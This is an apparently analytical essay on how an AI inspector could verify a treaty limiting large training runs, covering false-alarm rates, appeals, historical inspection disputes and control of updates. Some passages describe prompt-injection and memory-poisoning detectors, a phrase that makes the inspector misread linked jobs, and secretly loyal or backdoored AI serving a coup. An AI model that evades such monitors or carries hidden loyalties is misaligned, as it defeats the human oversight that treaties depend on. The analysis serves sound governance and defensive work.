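*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a classifier to work out which written security rules for AI coding agents had a matching control built into the software. By a strict standard, the classifier found every real match, but only 35% of the matches it reported were real. By a looser standard, 89% were real, but it missed about a third of the real matches. Its error rates therefore depended on what counted as a match. An AI inspector would also compare documents with rules, but its task would be harder because people might have written the documents to mislead it.

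All these rates depend on the records that testers chose. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for false information that attackers plant in an AI agent's memory. Its developers first measured false alarms on sessions where an attack had failed. When they ran the detector on 4,160 ordinary sessions, it flagged about 41%. Two states should therefore measure their inspector on ordinary records from working data centres as well as on invented cases.

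### Ten violations in a million checks

Suppose the two states check a million records a year, and ten contain a real violation. If the inspector detects 90% of violations and flags 0.1% of lawful records, twice the rate Anthropic reports for ordinary chats, it will raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

If p is the share of records with a violation, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

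pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

With a violation rate p of 0.00001, a detection rate d of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.001, 0.9% of alarms are true. Perfect detection would add one true alarm a year, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones. When violations are this rare, the states gain far more from fewer false alarms than from better detection.

The usual remedy is to recheck every flagged record. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, about 8 true alarms and 1 false one remain, so almost nine in ten are real. This result depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. The table shows what happens if the second check always repeats some of the first check's false alarms.

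| Share of false alarms that always recur | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| 1% | 8 | 11 | 42% |
| 10% | 8 | 101 | 7% |
| 50% | 8 | 501 | 2% |

Both checks read the same record, so they may well make the same mistakes. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tested detectors that look for hidden instructions in the text an AI agent receives. When it moved harmless user questions to a place where the agent expected a tool's output, false alarms rose in every model, in one case from 3.3% to 25.0%. An engineer who pastes a chat message into a log file could likewise cause false alarms in both of the states' checks. The results on voting among inspectors suggest that different models also share many of their mistakes.

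A second check of a different kind should do better. Anthropic found that its low-compute detector, which uses the chatbot's internal activity, and its separate classifier, which analyzes the text, each detected things the other missed. For the three 40-day jobs, the second check could use only the record of which files moved between storage and the chips, not the engineers' notes. That would help most with false alarms caused by odd wording.

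More frequent inspections also raise an honest state's risk of facing at least one false alarm. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated audits in which an honest party had about a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over four audits, the chance of at least one false alarm was between 16.5% and 19.5%. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm at each audit reduced this to 6.5% or less, though inspectors usually miss more violations with a stricter threshold.

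Allowing the verdict "cannot determine" can make an inspector look better than it is. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a detector that may allow a message, block it or refer it to a person. With referrals counted as alarms, it caught 94.77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.70% of harmless messages. With only blocked messages counted, it caught 0.80% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.51% of harmless messages. It referred 68.5% of all messages to a person. Most of the test messages must have been attacks, so it would refer a smaller share of honest traffic. The states should still publish how often their inspector fails to decide.

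### Why a bare verdict convinces nobody else

Suppose the alarm about the three 40-day jobs survives both checks. The inspecting state now has a signed message containing one word, "violation", and wants other countries to support sanctions. Those countries have only the inspecting state's assurance that the inspector is reliable. The inspected state can say that the model was wrong, or that the inspecting state rigged it.

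Cryptography can narrow this dispute. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. Protected hardware signs a file that links the hash of the application to the model, the scoring rules and the result. An appeal board can then check that the agency used the declared model and didn't alter the application or the score, without seeing the model. Two states could show outsiders such a record without exposing any training data, but like any attestation, it wouldn't show that the decision was right.

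The evidence that would show this is the storage log, the training scripts and the engineers' messages, which are the secrets the inspector exists to protect. Intelligence agencies have long had the same problem. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to open two undeclared sites. To make the case against it, in February 1993 the United States had to show the 35 governments on the IAEA's board secret satellite photographs of the sites, which revealed how good its cameras were. In April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council.

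Disputes are easier to settle when the evidence isn't secret. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had carried out a nuclear test in the Arctic, because they had seen activity at its test site and instruments had recorded a small shock in the region. Seismologists in several countries had their own recordings, which placed the shock under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. By November the CIA accepted that it had not been a nuclear explosion. A dispute over an AI training run would be harder to settle this way, because nobody outside the inspected state would have a recording of the run.

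### From a second run to a visit

The two states could agree in advance on a series of disclosures, each revealing more than the last and made only if the dispute is still unresolved.

The easiest step is to run the inspection again, on other hardware and perhaps with another approved model. A rerun can expose a hardware fault or an answer that could easily have gone the other way, but it reveals little else, because a model that misunderstood the engineers' notes will probably misunderstand them again. The states would also need exact control of the machine to repeat a result. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) put 948 questions to two models twice under identical conditions on shared commercial servers, and the results were not reproducible even with the deliberate randomness turned off.

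If the alarm persists, the inspector could release an agreed excerpt. For the three jobs, this might be two lines of the storage log, one showing the first job saving a file and the other showing the second job loading it. The specification should list the fields that may appear, and the inspector should remove the rest, such as the file's size, which would reveal roughly how many parameters the model has. Similarly, under a 1980 American law, a judge may let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary, or with a statement of the facts it would prove, if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence.

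An excerpt can mislead without its context, so the next step is for people to read the records together. In some British national security cases, the accused may not see secret evidence, so a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads it on their behalf, but normally may not discuss the case with them afterwards. In a treaty dispute, the accuser is the side that can't see the records, so the special advocate would argue for the inspecting state and would have to be someone the inspected state trusted to keep its secrets. A technical expert from a third country might be suitable, though few people know enough about large training runs, and most of them work for the companies that carry them out.

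Britain's highest court ruled in 2009 that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restrict their movements, must be told enough about the allegations to answer them. An inspected state has an equally good claim to know which records caused the alarm and which part of the rule it seems to have broken. But this information would also show a cheating state what to disguise next time.

The last step is a short-notice challenge inspection of the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host may protect secrets unrelated to the convention by covering equipment, switching off computers or limiting chemical tests to checking whether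 a listed chemical is present. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. In a data centre, switching off the computers would be a poor option because the inspectors would be there to check them.

As of 2025, no state had used this right, although the convention had been in force since 1997. An accuser takes a risk, because the inspectors may find nothing. In 1993, before the convention took effect, the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying thiodiglycol and another weapons ingredient to Iran. The ship waited at sea for about three weeks. Saudi officials, with American advisers, then searched it in port and found neither chemical. The United States did not apologise, and Chinese officials still bring up the incident. An AI inspector might make states more willing to ask for a visit, because the request would come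 from a procedure both sides had signed rather than one side's spies.

The draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It makes a challenge inspection harder to start and quicker to carry out. A majority of the treaty's council must approve the inspection. The host then has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the host and the accuser approve the inspectors. Speed matters for training runs because the three jobs finish only four days after they pass the limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least 12 hours' notice and then allows the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, so the run could finish before anyone entered the building.

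### An appeal inside the machine

An appeal proposed for the auditor in a box, the prototype in which both parties sign a plan for an enclave, would avoid most of this disclosure. An accused party would have a fixed time to respond in one of two ways, and the machine would judge the response under prompts that both parties have signed.

In the first kind of appeal, the inspected state makes a minimal correction to its data and the inspector runs the check again. Suppose a typing error in a log gives the second job the number of a file that belongs to the first. The state corrects one digit and the alarm disappears. In the second kind, the state proposes another question whose answer would explain the alarm. If the notes say that the second job "starts from Atlas", the inspector may conclude that Atlas is the first job's model. The state could propose asking whether Atlas is a data-cleaning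 program. If both states accept the question and the answer is yes, the inspector withdraws the alarm.

A correction that removes an alarm proves only that the alarm depended on that detail, so a guilty state could make an alarm disappear by changing one digit. The machine would need evidence that the correction is true, such as a second log that contains the right number and whose hash the inspecting state already holds. The prototype's developers also worry that a party could keep submitting slightly different appeals until one worked. They propose a permanent public list of every appeal, including the rejected ones, with a short note on each successful correction. The list would expose a state that had tried 40 times, but not one that had rehearsed on a private copy of the inspector.

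The proposal depends on the assumption that evidence exists to disprove any false alarm and that the accused party can supply it. The developers conclude that they can make the inspector more sensitive, since honest parties will clear themselves. Their reasoning is sound when the mistake is about a name or a number, but evidence can exist without the accused party having it.

In 2003, for instance, IAEA inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on equipment in Iran. Iran said the traces came from second-hand centrifuge parts bought abroad. Checking this required similar parts from Pakistan, which Iran couldn't have supplied itself. Pakistan let the agency test some in 2005, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. But Iran had also hidden other nuclear work for 18 years, and in September 2005 the governments on the agency's board still voted to find it in non-compliance,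 with 22 in favour, one against and 12 abstaining.

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows what can happen when the accused can't get the evidence. Horizon was the accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, that local post offices used from 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them. Until 2000, English law required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to prove that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed this rule, courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence of a fault. The branch managers couldn't do this, because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the detailed logs and the records of known errors. The helpline also told many of them that nobody else was having problems. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults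 in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once.

An inspected state would be in a stronger position than a branch manager, because it has its own records and a copy of the model. But a disk failure could destroy the only record of where the second job's parameters came from, or the explanation might involve a military project so secret that the state would rather remain under suspicion. Even if such cases are rare, they matter because there are so many false alarms. If appeals clear 98% of the 1,000 false alarms in the example and none of the 9 true ones, 20 false alarms and 9 true ones remain.

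Two rules follow from Horizon. First, a verdict should open an inquiry, and nobody should have to prove the machine wrong before the other side examines how it reached its answer. Second, both states should see a shared list of every alarm and its outcome, so that one fault affecting many sites isn't mistaken for many separate violations.

The states could estimate how often the inspector is wrong by having people review a random sample of alarms, including some that the accused state hadn't contested. Counting successful appeals wouldn't tell them this. For example, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals were about 11% of appeals, up from about 3% in the previous six months. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because most of the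 banned users never appealed and the bans also cover breaches of Anthropic's terms and use from unsupported countries.

### Malfunction or cheating?

A cheating state will want every alarm to look like a malfunction. If that works often enough, inspections stop deterring it. In the inspection game with a gain of 1, a penalty of 9 and an 80% chance of detection, the inspecting state had to inspect one case in eight. Let a be the share of detections that end in a finding of deliberate cheating, and suppose that the cheat keeps its gain the rest of the time. The required inspection rate becomes

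r = g / [ad(g + b)]

When a is 50%, the required inspection rate doubles to one case in four. When a is below 12.5%, even inspecting every case isn't enough, although the inspector still detects four violations in five.

Statistics can distinguish some malfunctions from cheating. Suppose tests before the treaty show that honest equipment fails one hash check in 10,000. An honest cluster with 2,000 checks should then have 0.2 failures on average, and only about one in 870 such clusters would have three or more by chance. But if the states monitor 100 honest clusters, there is an 11% chance that at least one will have three or more failures. The timing of the failures is often more informative than their number. If they occur mainly in the hours when a job saves its parameters, for example, cosmic rays are unlikely to be the cause.

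The states could also agree to respond to a fault in the same way whatever its cause. For example, any cluster with three failures in a quarter might face ten times as many checks for the next year, with no accusation. An honest state would lose some time and have a reason to replace bad equipment. A cheating state would gain little by blaming a malfunction, because the extra checks would follow anyway. This only works if the extra checks can detect what the original ones missed.

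Overreaction is just as dangerous. If each false alarm that reaches the two governments has a 5% chance of ending the agreement, one a year gives a 40% chance of collapse within ten years, and three a year give a 79% chance. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as more intensive inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets, and wants the parties to agree on them before any violation. He also warns that opponents of an agreement can exploit real technical doubts. During the test-ban talks, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, so opponents could always assume the worst. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same assumption about an unexplained alarm.

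The two states must also decide whether a disputed job may continue during an appeal. Letting it continue gives a cheating state time to finish its model, but stopping it means that every false alarm leaves up to 20,000 chips idle. Most states would tolerate one stoppage a year, but a thousand would shut down the industry, so an automatic stop makes sense only after the second check.

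## Who controls the inspector's updates, and does that control centralize authority?

An inspector that two states have tested, signed and locked will become less effective as AI changes, even if nobody alters it. The inspection protocols for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work, because the weapons have hardly changed. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection protocols to need continuous revision. Whoever revises the protocols can also change what the treaty forbids.

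### Why a frozen inspector decays

The inspector needs updates because cheats learn which disguises work, testers discover flaws, and engineers invent training methods that the checking specification doesn't mention. The limit of 10^26 operations can also go out of date. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then in three years a run of 1.25 × 10^25 operations will produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today, and the inspector will correctly report "no violation" because the run is under the limit.

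In the inspection game with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, an inspector that detected 80% of violations had to examine one case in eight to deter cheating. Suppose cheats learn enough every six months to cut the detection rate by a quarter. After two years the inspector detects 25% of violations and has to examine about 40% of cases. After four years it detects 8%, and even examining every case wouldn't deter cheating.

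### Changing the rule without renegotiating it

The inspector's main question is whether job B started from parameters that job A produced, "or from a converted, edited or averaged copy of them". If someone with access to the prompt added "or from answers that job A's model wrote", the inspector would start reporting distillation as a violation, although the two states never agreed to ban it.

A new model can have the same effect without any change to the text if it applies the term "edited copy" more broadly than the old one did. The states could run both models on the same agreed cases before they sign. People would then have to decide whether each changed verdict corrects a mistake or changes a rule.

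Whoever controls the question list can widen the inspection. The signing keys matter most, because the sealed machine runs any version with valid signatures. Someone who holds enough of these keys can replace the model, the prompts and the questions all at once.

French and Dutch police have already used a software update against a system's users. They took over the update server of EncroChat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers, and sent out a doctored version that made messages easy to intercept. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives this as an example of a system that failed through a component everyone had to trust.

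Reading each update carefully may not be enough to find a hidden backdoor. Abelson and colleagues also recount a challenge involving the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. One of its senior scientists was certain that the agency could find any backdoor in a program of less than 10,000 lines. His team couldn't find the traps that an engineer from Sandia National Laboratories had hidden in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines.

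### Apple's plan to scan phones

In August 2021 Apple announced software that would look for known images of child sexual abuse on its customers' devices. It would check only photos on their way to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and would work as follows:

1. Child protection organisations calculate a perceptual hash of each known image. Unlike an ordinary hash, it usually stays the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture.
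2. Apple accepts a hash only if organisations in two separate jurisdictions supply it, and includes the encrypted list in its operating system.
3. The phone compares each photo with the list and uploads an encrypted voucher with the photo. The phone itself can't tell whether there was a match.
4. After thirty matches, Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers, which contain low-resolution copies of the photos.
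5. The servers check the copies with a second, secret hash function. An Apple employee then looks at them before anyone makes a report.

The threshold of thirty relied on secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and thirty determine a curve of degree 29. The phone hides a key in such a curve, and each match gives Apple one point on it. Thirty points let Apple work out the curve and recover the key, but with only 29, every possible key still fits equally well.

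This made accidental reports very unlikely. If one innocent photo in a million matched by chance, an album of 10,000 photos would contain 0.01 false matches on average. Matches were much easier to produce deliberately. Within 48 hours after Apple's hash function was published, anonymous programmers had made harmless images with the same hash as a chosen target.

Abelson and colleagues objected that someone could widen the list without anyone noticing. Publishing abuse images is illegal, so outsiders couldn't check what the hashes stood for. Governments could order Apple to add other pictures, and two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could satisfy the rule about separate jurisdictions. An attacker could also alter a real abuse image until its hash matched that of a photograph of the Tiananmen protests. The child protection organisations would approve the image in good faith,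 and phones would then match the photograph.

Green Dam, software that China required on new computers in 2009, is a precedent for a scanner with undisclosed targets. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

Gurman (2021) reported that Apple denied its tool was a backdoor. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), the company said that users wouldn't have to trust Apple or any single government. Every phone in the world would get the same software, and Apple would publish a hash of the whole list with each version. 9to5Mac quotes a further argument that a protest photo on the list would have no effect unless someone also told Apple's reviewers to look for it and forced them to report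 it.

The reviewers protected against secret additions, but less well against a government that could give Apple orders. Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to centres run by a state-owned company. The published hash would have shown that everyone had the same list, but not what was on it. As Educated Guesswork points out, Apple could also replace the second hash function on its servers without changing the software on anyone's phone.

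Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In a letter to a campaign group the following August, quoted by AppleInsider, the company wrote that it couldn't carry out the plan without endangering its users' security and privacy. It also warned that scanning for one type of content could create a desire to search for others. Apple had accepted much of its critics' argument. But the system never ran, so nobody knows whether a government would have tried to widen the list.

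Two states could read every question in their specification, whereas iPhone owners couldn't read Apple's list. But the model's parameters are more like that list, because a hash shows only that the parameters haven't changed.

### The European dispute over message scanning

The European Union has debated a similar power since 2022, mostly in public. A temporary exemption from privacy law, adopted in 2021, let companies voluntarily scan private messages for child abuse. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed orders that could require them to scan, even on services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message.

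Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament refused, by 307 votes to 306, to extend the temporary exemption, so it expired on 3 April. In July more members voted against restoring it than for it, but they needed 360 votes to block it. KOSMO's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* counts 314 votes for rejection, and Mondaq counts 311. The exemption is now back in force until April 2028.

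Its opponents did gain something from the lapse. The new exemption rules out client-side scanning, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, and the old one didn't. Client-side scanning checks messages on the phone before they're encrypted, as Apple's plan would have checked photos.

Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. National governments want to let companies choose whether to scan everyone's messages, while the Parliament wants compulsory scanning of suspects only. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine governments want scanning to cover previously unknown images and grooming, in which adults approach children to abuse them. HeadTopics' *Chat scanning* reports that the Irish presidency of the Council, which represents the governments, proposed making the exemption indefinite in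 a paper of 27 November.

The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. On 2 December the German Bar Association warned that a new Irish proposal would remove the explicit protection for these messages, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. More than 600 researchers signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, told TechRadar that scanning only suspects is a mistake given the scale of abuse. The negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December.

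A temporary measure may therefore become permanent and cover more. But supporters of such measures have had to win votes and circulate drafts, which journalists obtained and opponents attacked. An update could widen an AI inspector's scope just as much without a vote or a circulated draft, unless the treaty requires them.

### How authority could centralize by stealth

Suppose the inspector for training runs works well, and forty more countries adopt it because building their own would be expensive. They would all depend on one model, one supplier and the two states that hold the signing keys. The machines already have access to the records of every large data centre, so it would take little more than an update to have them ask about military projects too. The key holders would have much of the power of a world authority over AI, without anyone having voted for one.

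Expense normally limits surveillance. Abelson and colleagues note that the average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, which discourages the police from listening to everyone. An installed inspector would remove most of that cost.

Farrell and Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), describe two advantages that a state gets from controlling the hub of a network. It can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under European sanctions and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

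A narrow verdict weakens the panopticon effect because the records stay inside the sealed machine, but it does much less to limit the chokepoint effect. If countries may buy AI chips only with a recent "no violation" verdict, whoever controls the updates can cut off a country's supply of chips by refusing to renew its inspector.

Leaving such a network can be very difficult. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, so that European firms could trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed only one transaction before closing in 2023. A country that had relied on a shared inspector for ten years might likewise have no inspectors of its own to replace it.

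The supplier could also be working for someone else. For decades, American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. Such systems could pass that loyalty on to their successors if they helped build them.

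An inspector that can only answer "violation" or "no violation" would be of little use in a coup. But if it were secretly loyal to one official, it could overlook that official's prohibited training run while reporting everyone else's. This is the technical backdoor again, except that an update could deliver it to every data centre at once. Forethought adds that confidential monitoring could help people plotting a coup, because they too need to check on one another.

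Some sensible improvements would also shift power towards whoever controls the software. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because states rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful protector. Automatic triggers would avoid that problem, but the people who set them would decide who is inspected.

### What narrow inspection might replace

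The argument about stealth compares an AI inspector with no inspector. If governments come to see large training runs as a serious danger, they may consider harsher measures, such as much wider spying on laboratories or a single world body that licenses every run. An inspector limited to one question could make those measures unnecessary. Forethought describes oversight systems in which no human has regular access to the underlying data, so officials have less data to misuse than in an ordinary investigation.

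The states can also write the limits into signed code. The machine could reject any question that isn't on the list, any output other than the two agreed words, and any software version without the required signatures. If the hardware enforces the code and no single party has enough keys to replace it, an official can't loosen these limits by reinterpreting them, as they could with a law or a promise to be careful.

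The reply is strongest when two equal rivals must both sign each update. For the forty countries that join later without keys, signed code protects only against changes that the two key holders disagree about. The inspector also may not replace other surveillance, since a government could keep its spies and use both.

### Who has to sign an update?

The secret sharing behind Apple's threshold can also split a signing key so that any three of five parties can sign together. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to impose a change and easier to block one. The table assumes that each party independently has a 5% chance of losing its key and a 5% chance of having it stolen.

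| Signatures required | Who can impose a change | Who can block one | Chance that lost keys stop all updates | Chance that a thief can forge an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Any three parties | Any three parties | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | Any four parties | Any two parties | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Five of five | All five together | Any one party | 23% | 0.00003% |

If an update needs approval from three of the five parties, a majority can rewrite the rules for the other two, and three allies would effectively control the updates alone. If all five must approve, any one party can block updates, and a state that has found a way to hide violations from the inspector has a strong reason to reject the update that would expose it.

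A mixed rule could require approval from both rivals and at least one of the other three. Neither rival could then impose a change on the other, and the two couldn't change the rules for everyone without outside consent. But either rival could still block any update. The treaty could discourage this by requiring a state that blocks an update to accept more frequent checks, or visits by human inspectors, until the two sides settle the dispute.

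Forethought proposes software that could help test such arrangements before anyone adopts them. It would model who gains power under a proposed charter and search for ways to abuse the charter. It would also help someone who wanted to exploit a weakness, so all the parties should have it.

### The internet's root key

The internet already depends on a shared key. The domain name system converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use, and the signatures that protect it from forgery depend on a single root key. ICANN, a nonprofit based in California, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices in two guarded buildings, one in California and one in Virginia.

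Four times a year, ICANN's staff and volunteers from several countries meet at one of the buildings for a ceremony. Seven volunteers at each building control access to the smart cards that activate the device, which needs at least three of the seven cards. The participants follow a published script while cameras stream the event. They use the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months, then lock everything away again. Restoring a backup would require the cooperation of at least five of another seven volunteers.

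In February 2020 a safe wouldn't open, and the ceremony was delayed several days while a locksmith drilled through it. Two months later the pandemic prevented most volunteers from travelling, so a small group signed nine months of working keys in one session. The rules were flexible enough to keep the system running, but only because people trusted ICANN to depart from its normal routine.

The ceremony protects the use of the key, but it doesn't determine what goes into the internet's central list of domains. Until 2016 the US government approved every change to that list. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain, .ru, and ICANN refused. The volunteers had no vote. Two states could copy the ceremony almost exactly, though they would want the two buildings in different countries. They would still need a separate rule about which updates they may sign.

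### Logs, delays, expiry and exit

Signatures work best in combination with other safeguards, each of which has a weakness of its own.

| Safeguard | What it offers | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Public update log | Everyone can see that a version has changed, and that all sites have the same one | A harmful change that nobody recognises |
| Waiting period | Each party has time to test an update and object | Cheating that exploits the old version in the meantime |
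| Expiry date | A version stops working unless the parties renew it | Routine renewal, or a refusal meant to end inspections |
| Separate inspectors | One bad update affects only one side's inspector | Each side rigging its own |
| Right to withdraw | A party can leave if others misuse the inspector | Dependence that makes leaving too costly |

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles technical changes with a compromise between a veto and a majority vote. Its Executive Council can recommend a change, which passes if no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the members' conference decides. An approved change takes effect 180 days later, which gives everyone time to prepare but makes the process slow.

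If every party must sign each new version, an expiry date lets one state switch the inspector off by refusing to sign. Without an expiry date, the old version would keep running. In Europe the lapse helped the people who wanted tighter limits, but under a treaty it could help a state that is cheating, so human inspections should take over automatically when a version expires.

Giving each state its own inspector does the most to keep authority from centralizing. Each state could update the model that inspects its rival whenever it liked, but both would have to sign any change to the question the model answers, the records it may read, or the filter on its output. There would be no common supplier to capture, but an inspector could still make a false accusation.

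A right to withdraw has to be practical as well as legal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice. A state leaving an AI treaty would also need its own working copy of the inspector, hardware to run it and people who understand it. Paying for these from the start would reduce the savings from sharing a system, but it would also give the key holders a reason not to abuse their position.

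### Emergency patches

Suppose that on day 60 of the three 40-day jobs, a tester discovers a phrase that makes the inspector treat linked jobs as unrelated. If every update must wait 90 days, the repaired inspector won't start work until day 150, a month after the run ends. Publicly explaining the repair would also reveal the phrase to anyone who wants to cheat. But allowing urgent repairs without the usual signatures would give control of the inspector to whoever declares emergencies.

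Rushed updates can also do harm by accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many customers had chosen settings that delayed new versions of the program, but those settings didn't apply to this update, which was a file of detection patterns. Two states could make the same mistake if they strictly controlled changes to the inspector's model but exempted its prompts and question lists as mere data.

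The states could limit what an emergency patch can do. A patch might make the inspector answer "cannot determine" for any record that contains the phrase, so that people examine the record. It could never add a question or release more information. Technical staff from both states would approve the patch within a day, try it at one site first, and install it elsewhere if it worked. The machine would delete it after 30 days unless everyone had signed a permanent version. The states should also cap the number of renewals, or temporary patches could follow one another for years.

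A malicious patch could still stop the inspector from reporting violations for a month by making it answer "cannot determine" to every question. Once repaired, the inspector could reread the stored records, but the forbidden model might exist by then.

Stolen signing keys would be a worse emergency, because a thief with enough of them could forge a patch that the inspector would accept as genuine. The states would have to switch the inspector off, send people to the data centres, and meet in person to create new keys.
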